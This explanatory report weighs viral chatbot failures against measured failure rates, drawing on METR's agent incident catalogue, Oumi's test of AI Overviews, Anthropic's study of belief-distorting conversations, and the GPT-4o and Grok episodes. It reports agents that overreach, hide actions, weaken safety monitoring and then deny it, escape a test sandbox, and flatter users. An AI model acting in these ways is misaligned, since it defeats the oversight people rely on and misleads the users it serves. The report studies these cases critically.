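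The first of these entries also collects press coverage of the study. The News International ran a headline saying that chatbots were "getting worse at following instructions", which treats a rise in the count as a rise in the failure rate. The software that labels the articles was inconsistent. It labelled most reports of the study as incidents, but one from The Cool Down as a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had reported direct harm.

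The monitor held about 18,700 entries by late 2026. The OECD notes that AI incidents have attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI investments, even if AI systems did as much harm as before.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, has a much smaller collection with more detail about each case. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR compiled the list for an assessment of agents used inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

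In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR grades each case for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended, and deception is the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that successfully hid its actions would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

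The cases came from three sources. METR took 18 from its own tests of what agents can do, where it had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. It kept those that looked most interesting after a quick review. Companies shared two cases anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three were in an OpenAI blog post. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

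### Why the counts can't rank companies

METR's list includes 21 public cases of misbehaviour by Anthropic's agents and three by OpenAI's. This sevenfold difference may only reflect how much each company publishes, not how often its agents misbehave. A company that looked for misbehaviour and described it in detail would supply more cases than one that never looked, so ranking companies by these numbers would favour those that disclose less. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Thirteen of the cases involve Claude Mythos Preview and one involves Claude Opus 4.6, but the catalogue doesn't include the number of tasks each model performed.

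Counts from X and the news have the same weakness for other reasons. Suppose one company's agent handles ten times as many tasks as a rival's and fails at half the rate. If users of both agents post the same share of failures, the more reliable agent's failures will appear in five times as many posts. In practice, the share posted will differ too. X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so a coding agent's failures are more likely to appear there than those of a chatbot for schools or hospitals. Journalists may also be more likely to report a famous company's failure than the same failure by a little-known one.

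The counts are also an unreliable way to rank kinds of failure. Mittal and colleagues found that Reddit posts were a poor guide to what users had experienced, and there is little reason to expect posts on X to be much better.

### What the counts are good for

A well-documented incident is evidence that a behaviour has happened at least once in real use. Before people collected posted incidents, much of the evidence that AI systems scheme came from experiments, and critics objected that researchers had contrived the situations or prompted the models to play a villain. Users who posted that an agent had lied about finishing a job were mostly trying to get work done, so their cases make it much harder to argue that such behaviour occurs only in laboratories.

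One good case is enough to show that a behaviour exists, and a large total can't make up for poor evidence of it. One screenshot in the study appears to show a Claude model hiding its reasoning from a second model that was meant to summarise it for the user. If real, this would be an important finding, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not verify the transcript, so the behaviour remains unproven.

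Posted failures can also give early warning. The incident with Yue's emails took place in February 2026. People were posting about it within days, while the AI Incident Database added it between May and July. If dozens of users suddenly report that the same agent is deleting their files, its developer should investigate immediately rather than wait for an estimate of the failure rate. More users could lose their files during a delay, which is worse than spending some time on a false alarm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare this to aviation, where reports of near misses can reveal a problem before a plane crashes.

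METR has called for independent inquiries into the causes of agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an inquiry would establish what a post leaves open, including which models took part, under what conditions the incident occurred and which safeguards were active.

Finally, researchers can draw testable hypotheses from the collections. Shaffer Shane and colleagues noticed several coding agents that deployed code after their users had explicitly prohibited it. They suggest that training a model to write code may give it an implicit goal of completing the code, which it pursues even when told to stop. They also found models that changed their behaviour because they wrongly concluded they were in a test.

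An experimenter could give a coding agent a thousand jobs, forbid it to publish anything, and count how often it published something anyway. Repeating the jobs with a general-purpose model would help show whether specialised training makes a difference. The posts can't show whether it does, but the experimenter might not have thought to test it without them.

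## How do measured failure rates compare with the viral record?

A few published figures on chatbot failures include a denominator. Most are from companies reporting on their own products, and the rest are from outsiders using whatever sample they could get. The figures also count very different things, so two of the best known, which concern the same Google product, could both be right even though they differ by a factor of more than half a million.

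### One in 7 million and one in ten

In May 2024, while the screenshots about glue and rocks were spreading, Google said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries on which AI Overviews appeared. In April 2026, The New York Times reported that roughly one overview in ten was wrong in a test that Oumi, an AI start-up, ran at the newspaper's request.

Google counted overviews that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, while Oumi counted overviews that got a factual question wrong. Suppose AI Overviews answers seven million different questions about when bridges opened and gives the wrong year for 630,000 of them. The error rate would be 9%, but Google could still report no violations, because a wrong date breaks no content rule. The two figures also describe different models, almost two years apart.

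Google may not have counted even the advice about glue as a violation. It discussed that advice among overviews that were "odd, inaccurate or unhelpful", and dealt with policy violations separately. If "unique" means that Google counted each distinct query once, a dangerous answer to a popular question would count no more than one that a single person saw. The figure also covers only the violations that Google found, by a method it didn't describe.

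Even if accurate, a rate of one violation in 7 million queries could still produce a steady supply of screenshots. If AI Overviews appeared on a billion different queries a day, there would be about 143 violations daily.

Google chose this number during an embarrassing episode. It had also tested accuracy, but gave no percentages, saying only that AI Overviews was about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature that displays key information with a link.

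### How Oumi tested AI Overviews

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of any AI Overview that appeared, and downloaded the passages it cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview gave the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited passages supported each statement in the overview.

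Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model powered AI Overviews, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The 91% figure excludes searches that produced no overview and some whose sources Oumi couldn't retrieve.

The citations were less reliable than the answers. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources. About 57% of the correct overviews contained at least one statement that the cited passages didn't support. Oumi also found that unsupported statements had become more common since Gemini 2, even though the answers had become more accurate. An unsupported statement may still be true, and Gemini may have drawn on parts of a page that it didn't link to, but a user who clicks the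 link may not be able to confirm the answer.

AI Overviews gave correct answers roughly nine times out of ten. Popular Science's *Study* reported that figure for summaries that were both correct and reputably sourced, which would have misled some readers.

Most of the errors Oumi found are ordinary mistakes rather than cases of a chatbot working against its user. A wrong date for a minor historical event rarely hurts anyone. An error comes closer to deception when a link appears to confirm it and the user has no reason to doubt it.

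### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. Google complained that the study used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark was known to be full of errors, and that the questions didn't reflect what people really search for.

The most important complaint is about the questions. Each SimpleQA question had to have a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, and it had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 produce a false answer. Questions selected because older models got them wrong are probably harder than the average factual search. But SimpleQA leaves out disputed and fast-changing subjects, as well as questions such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, and mistakes about these can do more harm.

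Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about the questions was "somewhat valid". He also said that outside tests were crucial and that Oumi had to use the ordinary search page because companies rarely give researchers a more controlled way to test such products.

Errors in the benchmark may matter more than Oumi suggests. Google prefers a fact-checked version with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. At 91% accuracy, the error rate is 9%, so a three-point difference could change it by a third.

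The objection to AI grading is weaker, since Oumi compared its judges' decisions with human ones. But the one sample it describes contains only 25 accurate overviews and concerns HallOumi's judgements about sources, so it is little evidence of how often GPT-5 marked a right answer wrong.

Oumi and Google both had something to gain. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, and its account of the study also advertises them. Google has far more at stake, and it has not published comprehensive accuracy figures that outsiders have verified, as David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology pointed out to Ortiz. The test is good evidence that AI Overviews got a substantial minority of hard factual questions wrong in early 2026, which nobody could have learned from screenshots.

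### From 9% to 225 billion

News reports then multiplied the error rate by Google's traffic, which is about five trillion searches a year. Popular Science concluded that AI Overviews produces tens of millions of questionable answers every hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year. This is the result if half of all searches produce an overview and 9% of those are wrong (5 trillion × 0.5 × 0.09).

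This calculation applies a rate measured on hard trivia to searches of every kind. Someone who types the name of their bank usually wants its website and isn't asking a question that an overview could get wrong. The share of searches with an overview is also uncertain. If it were a quarter, and 2% of overviews were wrong, there would be 25 billion wrong overviews a year, one-ninth of Chandler's figure.

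But 25 billion errors a year would still be nearly three million an hour. Hardly any of them go viral, because an error such as a wrong date looks correct to anyone who doesn't already know the answer.

### Gemini's self-loathing loops

In the summer of 2025, users posted screenshots in which Gemini failed at a programming task and then repeatedly wrote "I am a disgrace." In August, Google DeepMind told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company had already released updates to address it.

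The company's figure of "less than 1%" of traffic could mean one message in 200 or one in 200 million. If a service handled 100 million messages a day, the figure would allow for almost a million loops daily. "Traffic" could also mean messages, conversations or users. The company had an interest in making the bug sound rare, but its statement could be true even if the bug were very common.

The denominator also includes uses in which a loop was unlikely. If loops arose only during long programming tasks, and those tasks made up 5% of traffic, an overall rate of 0.5% would mean that one in ten of them ended in a loop.

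The loops were probably less harmful than they looked. A programmer who sees the same sentence dozens of times knows something has gone wrong and can stop. A short bug fix that quietly breaks another part of the program may waste much more of the programmer's time, but a screenshot of it would interest few people.

### Conversations that distort beliefs and choices

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much more detailed study from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer site, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person ends up with false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values.

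A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion, rating it none, mild, moderate or severe. They rated the potential for reality distortion as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief, such as that the government was plotting against the user, or supplied fabricated information. The potential for distorted value judgements was severe if the user systematically handed moral decisions to Claude, and the potential for distorted actions was severe if the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

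Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such reality distortion cases daily.

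The risk varied by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with around 5% of conversations about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate is low partly because so many people use Claude to write code.

Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with users than by inventing things. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude emphatically agreed over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The theories usually grew more elaborate over the conversation. This resembles the flattery that drew complaints about GPT-4o in 2025, but a single reply from the middle of such a conversation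 might look merely supportive.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. They had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and some immediately expressed regrets such as "it wasn't me".

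These are the study's clearest cases of chatbots failing their users, and the true rates are probably higher. Someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false. Most users who adopted a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation.

The figures for potential are harder to interpret as failure rates, because a user who consults Claude about every decision may be getting good advice. Labelling errors also matter when a behaviour is this rare. The software labelled about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that label to one harmless conversation in 3,000, about 500 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. But the first screening also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise,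 or as estimates for other chatbots.

### Approval from the users affected

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Approval was above average even when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users appeared to have judged or acted against their own values. The software often identified those cases by users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

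People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less agreeable reply. Still, the result helps explain why the viral record contains so few of these failures, since satisfied users don't see a failure to report. Someone who thinks Claude has helped them uncover a conspiracy might post the conversation, but they would present it as a discovery.

Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. But ratings have some of the same problems as posts. As models improve, fewer people have basic failures to complain about, so other conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal crises with a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations from a change in Claude's behaviour.

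Anthropic staff led this study of the company's own product, with outside co-authors. Outsiders can't read the transcripts to check the labels, but Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the software so that other companies could run the same test. They also reported findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including the high ratings and the upward trend. A company interested only in looking good would probably have published the "fewer than one in a thousand" figure without them.

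### Failures that the companies disclosed

The companies' 2026 disclosures about agents taking unwanted actions describe individual cases but don't give failure rates. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A few days later, ABC News reported two recent cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

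Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Viral posts were unlikely to reveal Anthropic's cases, which happened during evaluations and internal use, where no customer would see them. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the people who received it had little reason to suspect it came from an AI company's test.

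Even the companies were sometimes slow to detect or report incidents. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reported that the government didn't hear about it until September. Neither delay shows how long detection alone took, because a company may know about an incident for weeks before telling anyone.

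An outside organisation can sometimes reconstruct an incident from its own records. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) describes an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which an agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. The intrusion was real, but OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, so the incident is poor evidence of what its agents do for ordinary customers.

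Like METR's catalogue, a list of 19 cases gives no failure rate without the number of tasks that OpenAI reviewed.

A company could estimate how often its agents deceive people or take forbidden actions by having software flag possible cases in a random sample of tasks and having staff check them. Staff would also need to check some unflagged tasks to find out how much the software missed. This would cost more than publishing a list of incidents, but it would show whether the agents were improving.

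### What the providers leave out

Companies decide which conversations to analyse and which results to publish. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing collections of conversations that users had agreed to share. It covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025.

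*The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use* tests how much a company's choice of sample can matter. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and the economy, uses a filter that focuses on work. The Observatory's researchers reproduced that filter, and it removed 48% of the conversations in their own collection, according to MINT Research.

The 48% is a share of the Observatory's collection, which includes many other chatbots, so it doesn't show that Anthropic ignores half of what people say to Claude. A study of the economy also has good reason to focus on work. Anthropic said its reports follow the specific questions of its research teams. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, studied the kind of personal conversation that a work filter tends to remove.

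But the filter removes some subjects much more than others:

| Content | Share of removed conversations | Share in Anthropic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

In Sharma and colleagues' study, relationships and health were among the subjects with the most potential for distortion. A failure rate based only on conversations selected as work-related would therefore probably be too low, because it would leave out many of the conversations most likely to go badly.

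Broad categories can hide failures too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that AI companies may have reported erotic conversations under a general category such as content creation. A reader of such a report couldn't tell how common these conversations were, and so couldn't calculate how often they went wrong.

Independent studies also miss some conversations. In the later version of their study of old ChatGPT conversations, Potts and Sudhof excluded those tagged as adversarial or explicit. The Observatory has only conversations that people were willing to share, and it is small. If severe potential for reality distortion were as common there as on Claude.ai, its 24,521 conversations would contain about 19 cases, which is enough to show that such conversations exist but far too few to compare 52 models.

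Larger independent collections could help. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of Americans between July 2025 and June 2026. A failure that affected one conversation in 10,000 would occur about 340 times in it. The project found that one conversation in ten is mainly about health, the sort of denominator OpenAI's totals don't supply. Its first findings cover what people ask and when, but don't assess whether the answers served them well.

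As a compromise, Anthropic ran a pilot, described in its *Enabling independent research*, that let three outside groups study how people use Claude. The groups chose their own questions, but Anthropic kept the raw data, ran the analyses on its own computers and reviewed every output, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The researchers found friction in nearly half of the conversations, but that share isn't a failure rate, because friction often led users to explain more clearly what they wanted.

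### Rates and prominence side by side

Nobody has measured the online prominence of these failures on a common scale, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Kind of failure | Measured rate | Prominence online |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews that break content policy | Fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries (Google, 2024) | Very high in May 2024, with forgeries mixed in |
| Factual errors in AI Overviews | About 9% of hard questions (Oumi, February 2026) | High for the test itself, very low for a typical error |
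| Gemini's self-loathing loops | Less than 1% of traffic (Google DeepMind, 2025) | High in summer 2025 |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% of Claude.ai conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | High for a few tragic cases, low for the rest |
| Signs that users acted against their own values | 0.018% of Claude.ai conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Very low |
| Unwanted actions by OpenAI's agents | No rate; 19 published cases | High after disclosure |

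The rates can't be ranked because one is a share of queries, another of test questions and others of conversations. The two rows on AI Overviews come closest to a fair comparison, since they concern the same product. Even if the true error rate on everyday searches were a hundredth of what Oumi found, factual errors would be more than 6,000 times as common as the violations Google reported, yet people remember the answers about glue and rocks.

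## When has public outrage exposed a real and widespread fault?

Viral examples are poor evidence of how often chatbots fail, but they should not be dismissed, because companies' own measurements also miss problems and users have sometimes noticed a widespread fault before the company acted on it. In April 2025, users posted absurdly flattering replies from a version of ChatGPT that had passed OpenAI's tests and pleased the people who tried it. In January 2026, users posted sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, although X had never assessed Grok in its official risk reports. Both sets of posts deserved to be taken seriously without waiting for the companies' figures.

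### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Someone who was really ill could have got the same answer.

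OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company had not stopped the update. Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety checks and an A/B test, which tracked the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users trying the new version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

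OpenAI traced the sycophancy to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main measure counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.63. If the two measures count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, and training makes flattery more common although nobody intended it.

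OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test, so whatever the training had encouraged was likely to do well in the test. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar problem at Anthropic, where users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. A user may enjoy hearing that their terrible business plan is brilliant, but strangers who see ChatGPT's reply are more likely to notice that something is wrong.

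By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared the hidden instructions from before and after the rollback to look for the cause. But OpenAI had rewritten them as an emergency repair, so the differences may reflect the repair more than the original fault.

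OpenAI never published the share of replies that were sycophantic, but the fault was clearly widespread. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that the model as a whole had become noticeably more sycophantic and said that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

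### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account on X to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

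Three organisations separately estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample. Judging by their published summaries, the other two did not. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives its detailed counts. The third estimate comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

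| Organisation | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, published on 5 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

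These figures are more consistent than they look. AI Forensics judged that 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, which implies that about 43% of all the images showed such women, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH used a broad definition that included swimwear and classified images by what they showed, regardless of consent, so its figure of 3 million doesn't measure how many real people Grok undressed against their will.

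CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 in total. Because the estimate is based on only 101 cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through sampling error alone, even if CCDH classified every image correctly.

The problem was far larger than the viral examples suggested. Someone who saw 100 of these images would have seen one in 18,000, even on the newspaper's lower estimate. The examples were also fairly typical, since roughly half of what the account posted was sexualised. Outsiders could measure this because Grok published the images on X, where anyone could collect them. They could not count the images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

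Most of these images harmed people other than the user, including celebrities and apparently ordinary people on X, so they were not cases of a chatbot failing its user. One woman wrote to the account, "I didn't give you my permission."

X had not identified the problem in its own risk assessments. European Union law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

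Regulators have since confirmed much of what users reported. In June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the image tool had launched without proper safeguards and that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. The commissioner considered the safeguards still insufficient but can't force the companies to comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies rejected the findings and said they had removed illegal content and restricted the tool.

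A Dutch court went further in March, ordering xAI and Grok to stop making and distributing sexualised images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026). The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images* reports a penalty of €100,000 a day for disobeying. Other cases are unfinished. The European Commission is still investigating, and the British regulator Ofcom had not found X in breach of its duties by October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

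### Bing's hostile replies

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot version of its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of users. Within days, they were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them, or insisted that the year was still 2022. In the best-known case, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

In a blog post on 15 February about early feedback on its Bing chatbot, Microsoft reported that 71% of users who rated the chatbot's answers had given a thumbs up. It also acknowledged that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

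Two days later, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and each user to 50 questions a day. It said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Hostility was most likely in these long conversations, but Microsoft didn't publish the share of conversations that turned hostile. If one in ten of the long ones had, they would have made up only one in 1,000 of all conversations, but the risk would have been serious for anyone who liked to talk to Bing for hours.

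The limit was a crude fix that prevented most of the hostile replies by ending conversations early, including harmless ones. It did not correct the model's underlying weakness. Microsoft began to relax the limit within a week.

### Signs of a widespread fault

In these episodes, unlike one-off oddities, many people independently reported the same behaviour, and others could reproduce it fairly easily. The reports began suddenly, soon after a known change. Investigators or the companies later found at least part of the cause.

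| Episode | Many independent users | Easy to reproduce | Sudden start after a known change | Cause later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | Yes | Yes, an update | Changes to training |
| Grok's images | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Musk's post also drew in users | Missing safeguards |
| Bing's hostility | Yes | Mostly in long conversations | Yes, the launch | Long conversations, in part |
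| Gemini's message to a student | No | Not shown | No known change | No specific cause published |

Outrage that starts suddenly is especially informative because use of an established chatbot barely changes over a weekend, so growth in use cannot explain the posts. Over five months, use, failure rates and posting rates can all change a lot, which is why the rise in posts about scheming was so hard to interpret. If posts about flattery rose 100-fold in three days, the failure rate must have risen about tenfold even if publicity made affected users ten times as likely to post.

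This reasoning works less well for Grok. The number of images rose 14-fold largely because many more people asked for them. Grok may have complied just as readily with requests to undress people a month earlier, when few users asked. Musk's post and the publicity that followed may have attracted new abusers as well as critics.

Gemini's viral message telling Vidhay Reddy to die lacked these signs. It was almost certainly genuine, but the best-known second report probably wasn't independent, and nothing tied the message to a particular update. Google had good reason to investigate, but there was no evidence that Gemini was threatening many students.

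The signs are better at confirming a widespread fault than at ruling one out. If a chatbot has always given tenants subtly wrong advice, there will be no sudden start, and few users will notice or report the errors. A trending prompt can also produce the same signs without a widespread fault, because thousands of people may send it on the same weekend. It helps to check whether the behaviour also appears for people who weren't trying to provoke it. The cause usually emerges only after an investigation, so it can't help anyone decide whether to start one.

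Signs that a fault is real and widespread don't show how much harm it does. Letter counting became a recognisable topic on the Reddit forum for ChatGPT, mostly because of a viral question about how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". Many people could reproduce the mistake, so the fault was real and common, but hardly anyone needs a chatbot to count the letters in a word.

### Do complaints follow changes to the product?

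*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* offers a way to look for such shifts over a longer period. The paper used software to sort 137,154 posts into 128 topics, then set aside topics that were generic or outside its focus. It tracked each remaining topic's share of the posts with a line that could bend only at the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. To exclude flukes, it repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept only bends that appeared in at least half of them.

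Posts on two topics began to rise when GPT-4o was released in May 2024. Those about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% of the forum in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Those about attachment to the chatbot or its companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The timing is consistent with GPT-4o encouraging emotional use, but doesn't prove it. The method allowed trends to change only at release dates, so it would have attributed a change that began in June to a nearby release.

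Complaints coincided most clearly with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, making up 27.2% of posts in the following week. Many users named the change they were complaining about, so the connection is fairly clear even without statistics.

The study is much less informative about the flattering update of April 2025, because that update is not among the 12 releases and the method is poorly suited to brief surges. Attachment posts peaked that month, but the update was live for only the last few days, so it can't explain most of the peak.

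The study also tested whether someone watching the forum could have noticed the emotional use as it grew. Its monitoring system raises an alert when a topic becomes significantly more common than before, and was set to allow at most a 10% chance of a false alarm across the topics watched. By 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, the system would have flagged people relying on ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant.

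The alert benefits from hindsight, because the researchers already knew which topic would matter. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and perhaps nobody would have thought that important. With the topic definitions from early 2023, the system would never have raised the alert about therapy.

Counting complaints would probably not have revealed the trend either. Of the posts about therapy that weren't also about companionship, 20% told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Many of these users may have been right that it helped them. But more and more people were depending on ChatGPT in a new way, and OpenAI needed to know whether it was serving them well, even if they were happy with it.

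### The faults that wait

Companies that rely on outrage to find faults have a strong incentive to fix the most embarrassing ones first. On 8 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tool to paying users, and the following week it said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that these limits did not apply to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK reported that the platform still hosted explicit material (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

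It made sense to start with the public account, because an image that thousands of people can see may humiliate its victim more than one only its maker sees. But private images can also spread, and a woman whose colleague makes one may not know it exists, in which case she can't post about it or ask anyone to remove it.

Attention to one famous chatbot can also leave similar harms elsewhere unaddressed. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that about one in six of the women were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them, for example by a page linking their portrait to a tool for digitally undressing people. Manipulated images of eight women were still online. Shultz and colleagues point out that European rules rely on victims to find and report the images themselves,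 and that the strictest duties cover only the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small sites.

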